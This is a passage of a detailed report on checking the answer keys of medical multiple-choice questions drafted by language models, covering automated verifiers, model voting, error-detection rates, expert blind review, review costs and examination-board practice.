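The trial's percentages are consistent with the final check rejecting 18 of 200 sets and passing 182, of which three were faulty. Without that check, physicians found 14 faulty sets. If both results concern the same sets, the check caught 11 of the 14 faulty sets (79%) and wrongly rejected seven of the 186 sound ones (4%). These rates could be too favourable because the physicians saw the model's report before deciding and may have been influenced by it. Wang and colleagues believe the report helped physicians notice subtle faults.

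*MCQG-SRefine*, the system described earlier in which a model criticises and corrects its own drafts, also has GPT-4 answer each draft with the options shuffled. The cycle repeats until GPT-4's scores for the item pass a threshold. Two medical experts compared the refined items with ones that GPT-4 had written from the same cases without this process, and a third helped them reach a verdict. They preferred the refined item in 72.5% of comparisons and the unrefined one in 17.5%, and the rest were ties.

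Such a preference score does not measure how many errors the process found. Experts can prefer the item with the more realistic patient even when both items in a pair have a wrong key, so a refined set could win every comparison and still contain as many wrong keys as the original. To measure detection, a study would need to list the faults in the original items, then count how many the process flagged or missed and how many new ones it introduced.

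The researchers also built an automatic judge to replace the experts. Choosing ten of 30 criteria for their match with the experts' preferences raised the judge's agreement with the experts from a kappa of 0.226 to 0.539. This is moderate agreement about which item is better, and it does not measure how often the judge would detect a wrong answer key.

A teacher or student can use a simpler method with an ordinary chatbot. *Development of a Universal Prompt as a Scalable Generative AI-Assisted Tool* (Cho, Park and colleagues, 2025) provides a prompt for reviewing questions in the style of the first US licensing examination. The chatbot reviews, in turn, the learning objective, the patient case, the question, the options, the explanation, overall quality, sensitive language, and whether the item requires students to apply knowledge. It then suggests a revision and writes two new questions.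 The prompt does not call for a source passage, so the review does not test whether a source supports the keyed answer.

In a supplement, Cho reports testing the prompt on 20 questions written by groups of students. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed all the review steps for 19 questions, and Microsoft 365 Copilot did so for 18. These figures show that the chatbots followed the instructions, but a chatbot can complete a step and still make medical errors.

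The supplement's example contains such a mistake. The students' question describes a pickleball player with a positive test of "resisted wrist extension and flexion", and the keyed answer is Cozen's test, which is used for tennis elbow. Cozen's test resists only extension, while resisted flexion is a test for golfer's elbow. Copilot corrected the misspelling "Phalanx Test" to "Phalen's Test" and called the students' explanation thorough, but it repeated their mistake about Cozen's test in its own revision. The keyed answer is still the best option, but students would learn the test incorrectly.

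### What model votes have found

Comparing models' answers with the answer key has found real errors in the key. In *Beyond Accuracy*, McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026) gave 15 models 73 multiple-choice questions from three statistics examinations. They reviewed every question on which at most one model agreed with the key and found two wrong keys, both in a high school examination. One of these keys listed three sampling methods in the wrong order.

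The other questions with almost no agreement were sound but difficult, depended on an image, or needed a result from an earlier question that the models had not seen. McGee and colleagues do not report how many there were, so the share of false alarms is unknown. They also did not review questions on which several models agreed with the key, though the key could still be wrong if the models made the same mistake.

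In a larger example from medicine, all twelve models tested by Nananukul and Kejriwal disagreed with the answer key on 107 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models chose the same alternative answer. One question was whether a disability scale called the Barthel index is "alone" an adequate measure of outcome after a stroke. The key is "yes", but all twelve models answered "no". The 107 questions may have wrong keys, but this is unproven because no clinician has checked them and the models may have learned the same mistake.

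Claude Opus 5.5 then audited these keys and some others without knowing how the twelve models had answered. A second reviewer was told to defend the published key against each objection, and an objection stood only if that reviewer also rejected the key.

| Questions | Number audited | Objection stood | Key wrong or outdated | Another option equally good | Ambiguous or flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
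| All twelve models missed | 107 | 65 | 19 | 22 | 24 |
| Four leading models disagreed with each other | 445 | 60 | 6 | 15 | 39 |
| All twelve models answered correctly | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The audit suggests that a question is worth inspecting when the models all disagree with its answer key, but it also found faults in 60 questions on which the leading models were divided. It found no faults in the 60 questions it checked from the 1,448 that all the models got right. With a sample that small, the true rate of faults in that group could still be about 5%, or some 70 questions. The auditor was itself a language model, so it could share the other models' mistakes.

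A majority vote of all twelve models agreed with the key on 88.0% of questions, no better than the best single model's 88.3%, and cost about ten times as much. The vote's main advantage is showing whether the models agree on one alternative or choose several different ones.

Outside medicine, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) used answers from 114 models to look for wrong labels in seven question and preference sets. Item response theory relates the chance of a correct answer to a test-taker's overall ability, much as the discrimination figures described earlier relate an item to students' total scores. Of the flagged items, 81% had a wrong or subjective label, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. A teacher checking a new quiz is unlikely to have answers from 114 models, so this method suits large, permanent question banks better.

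### How many errors do the checks catch?

Sensitivity is the share of faulty items that a check flags, and specificity is the share of sound items that it does not flag. Both measures are needed because a check that flags every item has perfect sensitivity. In *FinVerBench* (2026), a test on company accounts, seven of 14 model runs reported an error in every statement, including the correct ones.

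No study seems to have published the sensitivity and specificity of an automatic check for wrong answer keys in medical multiple-choice items written by a current model. Some recent studies address related problems. Lombardi, Destere and colleagues (2026), in *Ambiguity Detection in Medical Exams via Large Language Models*, set out to score ambiguity in critical care items, and *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine* compares three models with expert consensus on quality. A model could agree with experts about overall quality and still miss wrong keys.

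The closest figures come from *MeditronFO* (2026), a project that generates training data for medical models. A clinician reviewed 60 generated items, and two models judged the same items. The project reports how many of the clinician's flags each model matched, along with kappa, from which one can calculate the number of false alarms:

| Model and fault | Faults found (sensitivity) | False alarms | Specificity |
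|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, factual error | 3 of 6 (50%) | 9 of 54 | 83% |
| Gemma-4-31B, factual error | 3 of 6 (50%) | 7 of 54 | 87% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, ambiguous question | 5 of 10 (50%) | 2 of 50 | 96% |
| Gemma-4-31B, ambiguous question | 3 of 10 (30%) | 0 of 50 | 100% |

With only six factual errors, the true sensitivity could be from about 12% to 88%. The clinician may also have overlooked errors that the models correctly flagged. Neither model is among the strongest of late 2026, so stronger models may well catch more errors.

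The usefulness of a check also depends on how many items were faulty to begin with. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) gives a formula for the share of accepted answers that are correct:

share correct = *at* ÷ (*at* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

Here *a* is the share of answers that were correct before the check, *t* the share of correct answers that the check accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Suppose 7% of a model's keys are wrong, and a check has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 85% for detecting them. Then *a* = 0.93, *t* = 0.85 and *f* = 0.50, and the share of accepted answers that are correct is 0.791 ÷ (0.791 + 0.035) = 0.958. The check therefore reduces the rate of wrong keys from 7% to about 4% among accepted items. Out of 1,000 items, it would flag about 175, of which only 35 would have wrong keys.

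Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, had Qwen3-Max draft 160 open-ended questions from European heart disease guidelines. An automatic verifier checked, in four passes, each question's format, whether it was answerable, whether its wording gave away the answer, and whether its numbers matched the source. After these checks, a specialist in internal medicine reviewed all the questions and corrected 40 of them (25%). The study does not classify the corrections, so some may concern wording rather than medicine.

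The same researchers also tested a verifier on individual medical claims. GPT-5.4 answered the questions from memory, and the verifier, GPT-4.1-mini, compared each claim in those answers with passages from the guidelines. The verifier flagged 606 claims, of which 284 (47%) were errors. Another 235 agreed with the guidelines and were flagged by mistake. Most of the rest followed another source or an older version of the guidelines.

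The specialist also reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts. The results suggest that about 3.2% of the 14,274 accepted claims, or roughly 450, were wrong. The verifier had caught another 284 errors, so it caught about 39% of all wrong claims (its sensitivity), with a plausible range of 23% to 75% because of uncertainty in the specialist's sample. It accepted about 98% of correct claims (its specificity).

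Repeating the check caught more errors. A single run caught 36% to 41% of the confirmed errors, depending on how the system searched the guidelines, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. These percentages leave out errors that no run flagged. Repeating the check also produces more false alarms, so it suits a teacher who would rather review a few extra questions than miss a wrong answer key.

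*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an audit of 1,047 answers in a test of clinical calculations. An answer counted as a likely error only if at least four of five runs flagged it, and 279 answers met that standard. Physicians agreed with the audit in all seven cases they reviewed, but with so few cases, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 59%.

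Rewriting an item after a check can introduce errors. In the cardiology study, 17 of the 49 genuine errors left in the final answers came from the correction step. If a verifier rejects a correct key, a model that has to satisfy the verifier may replace the key with a wrong one. Any rewritten item therefore needs to go through the checks again.

### When the verifier shares the writer's mistake

All these checks are weaker if the verifier makes the same mistakes as the writer. Suppose a model marks chlorphenamine as the first drug for anaphylaxis because it has learned the wrong rule. Another copy of the model will probably choose chlorphenamine too, and the item will appear sound.

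If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, a verifier that gets 7% of four-option items wrong and spreads its mistakes evenly over the three wrong options would agree with a given wrong key only about 2% of the time. Models checking their own work can accept wrong answers far more often. In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025), a system based on Llama 3.1 70B accepted 100 of its own 115 wrong answers (87%) to a set of mathematics problems. A smaller version, based on Llama 3.1 8B, accepted 70 of its 205 wrong answers (34%), but also rejected 29 correct ones.

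A different model may catch more errors than the one that wrote the text. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of whether models can spot fabricated references, GPT-5.1 caught 66% of the 90 fakes it had written itself, while two other models caught 72% and 73%. The difference is six or seven references, so it could be due to chance.

Two models can also make the same mistake because they are given the same material. In the cardiology study, GPT-5.4 reviewed the flagged claims using the same passages GPT-4.1-mini had been given, and upheld 113 of the 235 mistaken flags. Both are OpenAI models, which may have contributed to the shared mistakes. Disagreement between them was more informative. Among the accepted claims the specialist reviewed, three of the 11 that GPT-5.4 disputed were wrong, compared with two of the other 89.

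When one model revises an item until another copy of it finds no more errors, the errors that remain are ones the model cannot detect, so running the same check again at the end will find few of them. A verifier is more likely to find them if it has information the writing model lacked, such as a current guideline on anaphylaxis for the chlorphenamine item.

A medical school could test its verifier by taking 100 items that specialists have confirmed, moving the key to a distractor in half of them, and counting how many altered and unaltered items the verifier flags. This would probably overestimate how well the verifier detects natural errors. A model that can answer the item correctly will easily detect a key moved at random, whereas a writer's wrong key is more likely to be an answer that other models would also choose.

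## What review should a question pass before students see it?

An expert should answer a question before seeing the answer key, then mark the sentence in the source passage that supports the answer. Neither step appears in the published review procedures for medical questions written by language models. Those procedures cover most of the other steps, from choosing a learning objective to withdrawing questions that perform poorly with students.

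### A sequence of nine steps

Sze and colleagues set out the most detailed sequence, which has eight stages. Educators first define the topic, the learning objective and the level of reasoning. They give these to the model with a sample question and writing guidance, and the model drafts a question and its explanation. The educators check the medical content, the wording, the answer key and the fit with local guidelines, then review the distractors separately. Trainees answer the questions without knowing who wrote them. Finally, the educators analyse the answers and accept, revise, quarantine or retire each question.

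This sequence includes no source passage, automatic check or blind answer from an expert. The table adds them and shows where each step comes from.

| Step | Proposed by | Inferred from the evidence and untested |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the learning objective and the source | Sze and colleagues (objective), Reid and colleagues (both) | – |
| 2. Keep the passage with the item | Reid and colleagues (traceable sources and a record of edits) | Storing the exact text and its date |
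| 3. Run automatic checks | Reid and colleagues | Comparing answers with and without the passage |
| 4. Have an expert answer before seeing the key | Leite and colleagues used this on school reading tests | The whole step, for medical items |
| 5. Have the expert mark the supporting sentence | – | The whole step |
| 6. Check distractors, explanation and local guidelines | Sze and colleagues | Checking the explanation sentence by sentence |
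| 7. Pilot the item | Sze and colleagues, Linde and colleagues | – |
| 8. Analyse the responses | Sze and colleagues, Linde and colleagues | – |
| 9. Accept, repair or withdraw | Sze and colleagues, AI MedEd Observatory | Sending repaired items back to step 3 |

Even the review steps that come from a named source are based mostly on professional judgement. Sze and colleagues suggest comparing raw drafts, routinely edited questions and questions with carefully reworked distractors to find out which kind of review helps most.

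### Before an expert sees the item

Reid and colleagues consider a request for "15 questions on cardiac physiology" too vague. They advise giving the model specific lecture notes, transcripts or guidelines, and recording which learning objective each item tests. For the metformin notes used earlier, the objective might be "decide whether a patient can stay on metformin as kidney function falls". A reviewer could then reject the vitamin B12 item because it doesn't test that objective, even though its keyed answer is correct.

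Reid and colleagues also want teachers to be able to trace and verify an item's source, and institutions to record prompts, edits and review decisions. They warn that keeping these records by hand could use up the time saved, so software should collect them where possible. The record should include the source passage, with its edition and date. When the English guideline on type 2 diabetes changed in February 2026, a teacher with such records could in a few minutes have found every item written from the old version.

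The automatic checks come next because they take little effort to run and faulty items can be sent back before a doctor spends time on them. Reid and colleagues suggest screening for wrong keys, ambiguous wording, bias and overlap with existing items. Comparing a verifier's answers with and without the passage, as described in the previous section, would cover the first two.

A general judgement of quality is a poor substitute for these specific checks. In *Toward Automated Evaluation of AI-Generated Item Drafts in Clinical Assessment*, Afrin, Ha and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether physicians would find a GPT-4 draft a helpful starting point. Their best model was right for 60% of 512 drafts, compared with the 55% they would have got right by calling every draft helpful.

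One of those drafts suggested acute kidney injury, but the answer marked correct was about blood and protein in the urine. A physician objected that the question lacked focus and did not fit its answer. GPT-4, as the judge, rated the stem as clear and recommended only rewording the answer.

### The expert answers first

The expert should review the question in three stages. First, the expert sees only the stem and options, as a student would, chooses an answer, and notes any missing fact or second defensible option. Next, the expert also sees the source passage and marks whatever supports the answer, such as two sentences or a table row. Finally, the expert sees the key and explanation.

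Hiding the passage at first keeps the expert from using it to fill gaps in the stem, and hiding the answer key keeps them from looking only for reasons to accept the keyed answer.

In the earlier item about a man whose eGFR falls to 40 after years on metformin, the model wrongly gave "Stop it" as the key, and a reviewer who saw the key before answering might approve it. An expert who answered first would probably write that the decision depends on the benefits and risks for this patient. The sentence to mark in the source is about patients who *already take* the drug, and it does not support the key.

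If the expert's answer differs from the key, either could be wrong. Applying a reviewer's correction without a further check can introduce an error, as when the Israeli specialists replaced a correct key on treating a clot. A second expert should review the disagreement, and whoever changes the key should record a current source that supports the change.

### Distractors, explanations and local rules

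Sze and colleagues recommend reviewing the distractors separately. Each one should represent a common misconception, an error of reasoning or a near miss. Editors should look for implausible options, grammatical patterns that hint at the correct answer, options of a different kind from the correct answer, and near misses so broad that a knowledgeable candidate might reasonably choose them. They should rewrite a weak distractor around a particular misconception, or remove it if they cannot think of one.

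In the metformin item, "Halve the dose" passes this test because it should attract students who know to reduce the dose when kidney function is poor but have forgotten that metformin must be stopped below an eGFR of 30.

Sze and colleagues think editors naturally focus on the medicine, the keyed answer and the wording. Eight clinicians helped with the review in their study, yet over half of the generated items still had at least three distractors that hardly anyone chose. The study's workflow included a distractor review, but each item had only one round of editing, so it is hard to tell how thorough that review was.

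A reviewer should check an explanation one sentence at a time, because a dangerous sentence about adrenaline can appear next to a true one about histamine. The reviewer should also open any document the explanation cites and find the claim in it.

The check against local guidelines needs someone who practises under them. Reid and colleagues warn that a model may present one region's practice as universal. UK and US advice on starting metformin differs, so an expert from either country could approve an answer key that is wrong for students in the other.

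### From the pilot to a decision

In a pilot, the teacher gives the items to students similar to those who will use them, before any marks depend on the result, and then checks the results for the signs of a wrong key described earlier, such as a distractor that strong students prefer.

Sze and colleagues would bar an item with negative discrimination from reuse until someone has reviewed what it tests, its wording, its key and its distractors. They would also revise an item with several unused distractors, even if its difficulty is acceptable. When an item's fault is unclear, keeping it out of use is a useful alternative to deleting it, because a small pilot can make a sound item look bad by chance.

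A repaired item should go through the automatic checks and then expert review again, because repairs can introduce new errors. If the repair changes the options, the old pilot data no longer apply, and the item would need a new pilot before being used in an examination.

### How well do human reviewers agree?

Expert review is the main safeguard in all these sequences, but experts often disagree. Afrin and colleagues, most of whom work at NBME, asked ten physicians who had long experience writing exam questions to judge drafts by GPT-4. Two physicians judged each draft, which counted as helpful if it needed only minor changes. The pairs agreed on 67.1% of drafts, with a kappa of 0.223 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The strictest physician rated 47.1% of the drafts they reviewed as helpful, and the most lenient rated 88.8% as helpful.

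These physicians were judging how much work a draft needed, which is more subjective than whether its answer key is wrong. The four experts who rated 24 items for Linde and colleagues were also making subjective judgments. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.18 on whether an item suited an examination and 0.07 on its teaching quality. Linde and colleagues recommend training reviewers on a shared rubric and measuring their agreement before using the items.

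How strict reviewers are can also affect how good a model seems. In *Evaluating artificial intelligence-generated multiple-choice questions in clinical pathology*, faculty reviewed 260 generated items, keeping 41.5% unchanged, editing 33.1% and discarding 25.4%. They kept 60% of the molecular pathology items unchanged but discarded 42% of those on clinical microbiology. The model may have been worse at microbiology, but if different people reviewed the two subjects, stricter microbiology reviewers could also explain part of the gap.

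No published study seems to have measured how many wrong answer keys physicians miss when they review generated medical questions. In QUEST-AI, an earlier project cited by Afrin and colleagues, three physicians and two medical students reviewed generated questions. They unanimously accepted 64% and flagged the rest for problems such as a wrong answer key or several correct options. These results don't show how many faults all five reviewers missed.

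It is also unknown whether seeing the key makes reviewers more likely to accept it. The physicians in the NBME study saw the key with the stem, and the annotators in ClinIQLink, the textbook project described earlier, saw each answer beside its question. Neither study had a comparison group that answered first, so neither could measure this effect. Researchers could do so by giving two groups of physicians the same items, some with known wrong keys, and hiding the key from one group.

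Reid and colleagues say generated items need more scrutiny than human-written ones because errors in generated items can be hard to detect. But they also cite a study that found technical flaws in 70% of the questions in a Spanish residency entrance examination. Linde and colleagues recommend review by several experts whoever wrote the item. Giving reviewers a mixture of both kinds without labels would make it unnecessary to settle this disagreement, and would keep reviewers from looking harder at one kind. This was not done in Singapore, where the editors knew which items ChatGPT had drafted.

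### Why ClinIQLink reports both high and low agreement

Colelough and colleagues measured agreement on whether question-answer pairs were valid and report an average weighted kappa of 0.92 but an average Fleiss kappa of only 0.23. The two figures differ mainly because nearly all the pairs got the same verdict.

Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

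Two annotators judged each of 410 short-answer pairs and disagreed on 15, so they agreed on 96.34%. Suppose they never both gave the rarer verdict, presumably "invalid". Only 15 of their 820 verdicts were then of that kind. Two people handing out verdicts at random in those proportions would agree on 96.41% of the pairs, and

κ = (0.9634 − 0.9641) ÷ (1 − 0.9641) = −0.02

This matches the Fleiss kappa that Colelough and colleagues report for short answers. The same assumption reproduces their figures for the two inverse formats. Across these three formats, annotators disagreed on 30 of 1,007 pairs and apparently never agreed that a pair was invalid. Their raw agreement was 97% mostly because they rarely judged a pair invalid.

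True/false questions had a Fleiss kappa of 0.84, even though annotators disagreed about them more often, on 27 of 367. Both verdicts were apparently common for these questions, so the agreement expected by chance was much lower.

Weighting does not explain the high figure, because it gives partial credit for near misses on a scale, and a choice between "valid" and "invalid" has none. The researchers do not show the full calculation, but 0.92 is almost exactly what the formula gives if chance agreement is set at 50%, as it would be if half the pairs were invalid. The 0.92 therefore shows that annotators seldom disagreed, but the low Fleiss kappa suggests that they rarely identified the same pairs as faulty. The low figure is more relevant to a teacher who needs reviewers to find a few bad items among many good ones. Neither figure covers multiple-choice items.

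### What the review costs

Annotators in ClinIQLink took an average of 2.05 minutes per judgement and were paid $20 an hour, which comes to $0.68 per judgement. Colelough and colleagues give this figure as the cost of verifying an item at the first stage. It is only approximate, because the average also includes a second experiment, in which annotators ranked eight models' answers, and the time varied greatly between the two.

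At these rates, judging each of 200 items once would take 6.8 hours and cost about $137. At the 3.21 minutes per item reported for QUEST-AI, it would take 10.7 hours. A specialist paid $150 an hour would cost about $5 per item even at the faster speed.

These times cover reading and judging, and repairs take longer. The Royal College of Anaesthetists' *Integrating AI into exams* puts the examiner time for one of its single-best-answer questions at two hours or more, including the first draft, peer review and quality checks. At that rate, 200 questions take at least 400 hours. A model can shorten the drafting, which is where AI MedEd Observatory finds most of the time savings. Sze and colleagues did not record how long prompting, editing and repairs took, and ask future researchers to do so.

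### A batch of 200 items

Suppose a model writes 200 items and 20 have wrong keys. An automatic check catches 80% of the wrong keys and wrongly flags 10% of the sound items:

| | Wrong key | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 18 | 34 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 162 | 166 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The check flags 34 items, of which just under half have wrong keys. It misses four wrong keys among the other 166, so the error rate falls from 10% to 2.4%. A 20-item quiz drawn at random from those 166 would still have about a 40% chance of containing at least one wrong key.

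The assumed check is also better than those measured so far. A check with the rates used in the previous section (50% sensitivity and 85% specificity) would flag 37 items and leave ten wrong keys among the other 163.

An expert could then answer every item blind. If the expert also catches 80% of the wrong keys, and the expert's mistakes are unrelated to the check's, the four wrong keys that remain will fall to 0.8 on average, or about one in every 200 items. The expert will also dispute some correct keys, and someone will have to settle those disputes.

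The gain shrinks if the expert and the check tend to miss the same errors. In each row below, the expert catches 16 of the original 20 wrong keys, and the teacher fixes every error that either of them finds:

| Overlap in what they miss | Expert catches, of the check's 16 | Expert catches, of the other 4 | Wrong keys left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 12.8 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Mostly shared | 15 | 1 | 3 |
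| Completely shared | 16 | 0 | 4 |

An expert with an 80% success rate can therefore remove most of the remaining errors or none of them, depending on how often the expert and the model make the same mistakes. They are likely to do so where a rule has changed. For example, a doctor who learned the old creatinine limits for metformin and a model trained largely on texts that repeat them could both accept the same outdated answer. Giving the expert a current guideline after they have answered the question without seeing the key should help.

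Sending the expert only the 34 flagged items would save 83% of the reading, but the four wrong keys that the check missed would reach students.

### What a clean sample can show

A teacher with a large bank might have an expert check a random sample of 60 items. If the expert finds no wrong keys, the rate in the whole bank could still be about 5%. When a proportion *p* of the items have wrong keys, the chance that 60 random items include none is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. Setting this to 5%, the usual limit for a 95% confidence bound, gives

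*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049

A bank of 1,000 items could therefore contain nearly 50 wrong keys even if an expert finds none in a sample of 60. To rule out an error rate above 1%, the expert would have to check about 300 items and find no errors. These figures assume that the expert notices every wrong key. If the expert notices only 80% of them, the upper limit on the error rate after 60 clean items rises to about 6%.

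In the batch above, four of the 166 unflagged items have wrong keys, and a random sample of 60 would miss all four about 16% of the time. Sampling can help decide whether a model or prompt is too poor to continue with, but it cannot show that the items outside the sample are sound.

### What examination boards require

NBME describes using language models only for first drafts. According to its *2025/2026 Annual Transparency Report* (2026), its researchers are exploring "starter drafts" for expert writers. Physicians and other health professionals on its committees then write and vet each question before the standard quality checks. Heather McNaw, who co-chairs a committee for the US licensing examination, says many of these drafts have sped up the first stage of writing, but she finds it easier to start from scratch when a question requires several layers of decisions. In the report, NBME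 does not say how many drafts the committees reject.

The standard process already involves many people. At NBME, committee members write questions in their own field, work with staff on style, and then meet as a committee to review and approve each question (*Journey of an Item*, 2026). NBME pretests the approved questions before they count towards a score. At the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which certifies specialists, a task force writes the questions, mentors advise new writers, and a separate committee reviews and approves every question (*Exam Development Process*).

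In the UK, the medical royal colleges run postgraduate examinations, and the General Medical Council approves their processes. The Royal College of Anaesthetists has a working group building a framework of "human-led quality assurance" for questions that examiners draft with generative AI. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges' *Quality assurance processes for exams* (March 2026) is more general. According to Clinical Services Journal's *GMC welcomes new guidance to strengthen quality assurance in postgraduate medical exams*, it followed the council's concerns about examination errors and describes ways to prevent marking mistakes. A wrong answer key also causes marking errors, whether a person or a model wrote the question.

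The Association of Test Publishers, an industry body, offers broader guidance. NBME's *Kimberly Swygert reelected to ATP Board of Directors* (2026) lists three of the association's white papers, which cover AI policies for assessment organisations (2024), generative AI in test development (2025) and human oversight (January 2026).

Some medical schools already use generated items in graded exams. A final examination at Saarland University in Germany included items that were drafted by GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then reviewed and edited. *Can students identify AI?* reports that these items did not differ from national licensing items in difficulty, in how students spread their answers across the distractors, or in how well students thought the items fitted the curriculum. The study still recommends structured expert review.

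### How much review does a practice quiz need?

Sze and colleagues set a lower threshold for practice items than for examinations. An edited item can be useful for practice before it has good statistics if educators have checked its facts, it has a clear explanation, and nobody treats the score as evidence of competence. An examination item should also have acceptable discrimination, working distractors and a defensible key, and should add to the test's reliability. Reid and colleagues recommend several levels of review for high-stakes examinations, including review by senior staff who know the subject.

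Combining these thresholds with the untested steps gives a possible division of work:

| Review | Practice quiz | Examination |
|---|---|---|
| Source kept, automatic checks run | Every item | Every item |
| Blind answer and supporting sentence | One expert | At least two experts |
| Explanation | Every sentence | If students will see it |
| Distractors | Remove any that are also correct | Rework each around a misconception |
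| Pilot | Collect data during use | Before the item counts |
| Discrimination | Investigate negative values | Require an acceptable value |

One argument for reviewing practice questions more lightly is that students would probably get far fewer of them otherwise. At two hours per question, a bank of 1,000 would take 2,000 hours. The experiments described earlier found that practice tests help students learn even when some distractors mislead them, and a bad practice question doesn't lower anyone's mark. Some checks are also less useful for practice, because a practice quiz doesn't need to rank the class reliably, and a question that everyone answers correctly can still be good revision.

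These are good reasons to drop the pilot and relax the statistical standards, but not to skip the medical check. A wrong key in a practice quiz can teach a false fact, and nobody may ever analyse the responses that would expose it. An expert can answer a question blind in perhaps two or three minutes, so this check would limit the supply of questions far less than a full examination process. OnExamination, a commercial question bank, describes a similar policy in *How we are using AI*, which says that expert doctors check all its questions, including those written with AI.

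Students can help find the remaining errors if the quiz lets them report an answer key they doubt, as Reid and colleagues recommend for assessments generally. Sze and colleagues want generated practice questions labelled. Reid and colleagues would tell students that a test includes generated questions but not which ones, because students might answer those differently. Hiding the labels makes sense in a pilot, which uses students' answers to evaluate the questions, but in a practice quiz a label could remind students that a surprising key may be wrong.

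Sze and colleagues suggest moving practice items that perform well with learners into supervised item banks, and eventually into examinations. This would provide response data with little extra work, but students who had practised an item might remember the correct answer in the examination. A school that does this should withhold the items from students who will sit the next examination, or reserve a separate set and pilot it under supervision.

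A student who writes questions with a chatbot the night before a test has no expert to ask. The student can still give the chatbot a current guideline as the source, ask it for the sentence that supports each key, and have a different company's model answer the question without seeing the key. If that answer differs from the key, the student has a reason to read the guideline. If both models have learned the same outdated rule, they will agree, and the student can catch the error only if the guideline shows it.
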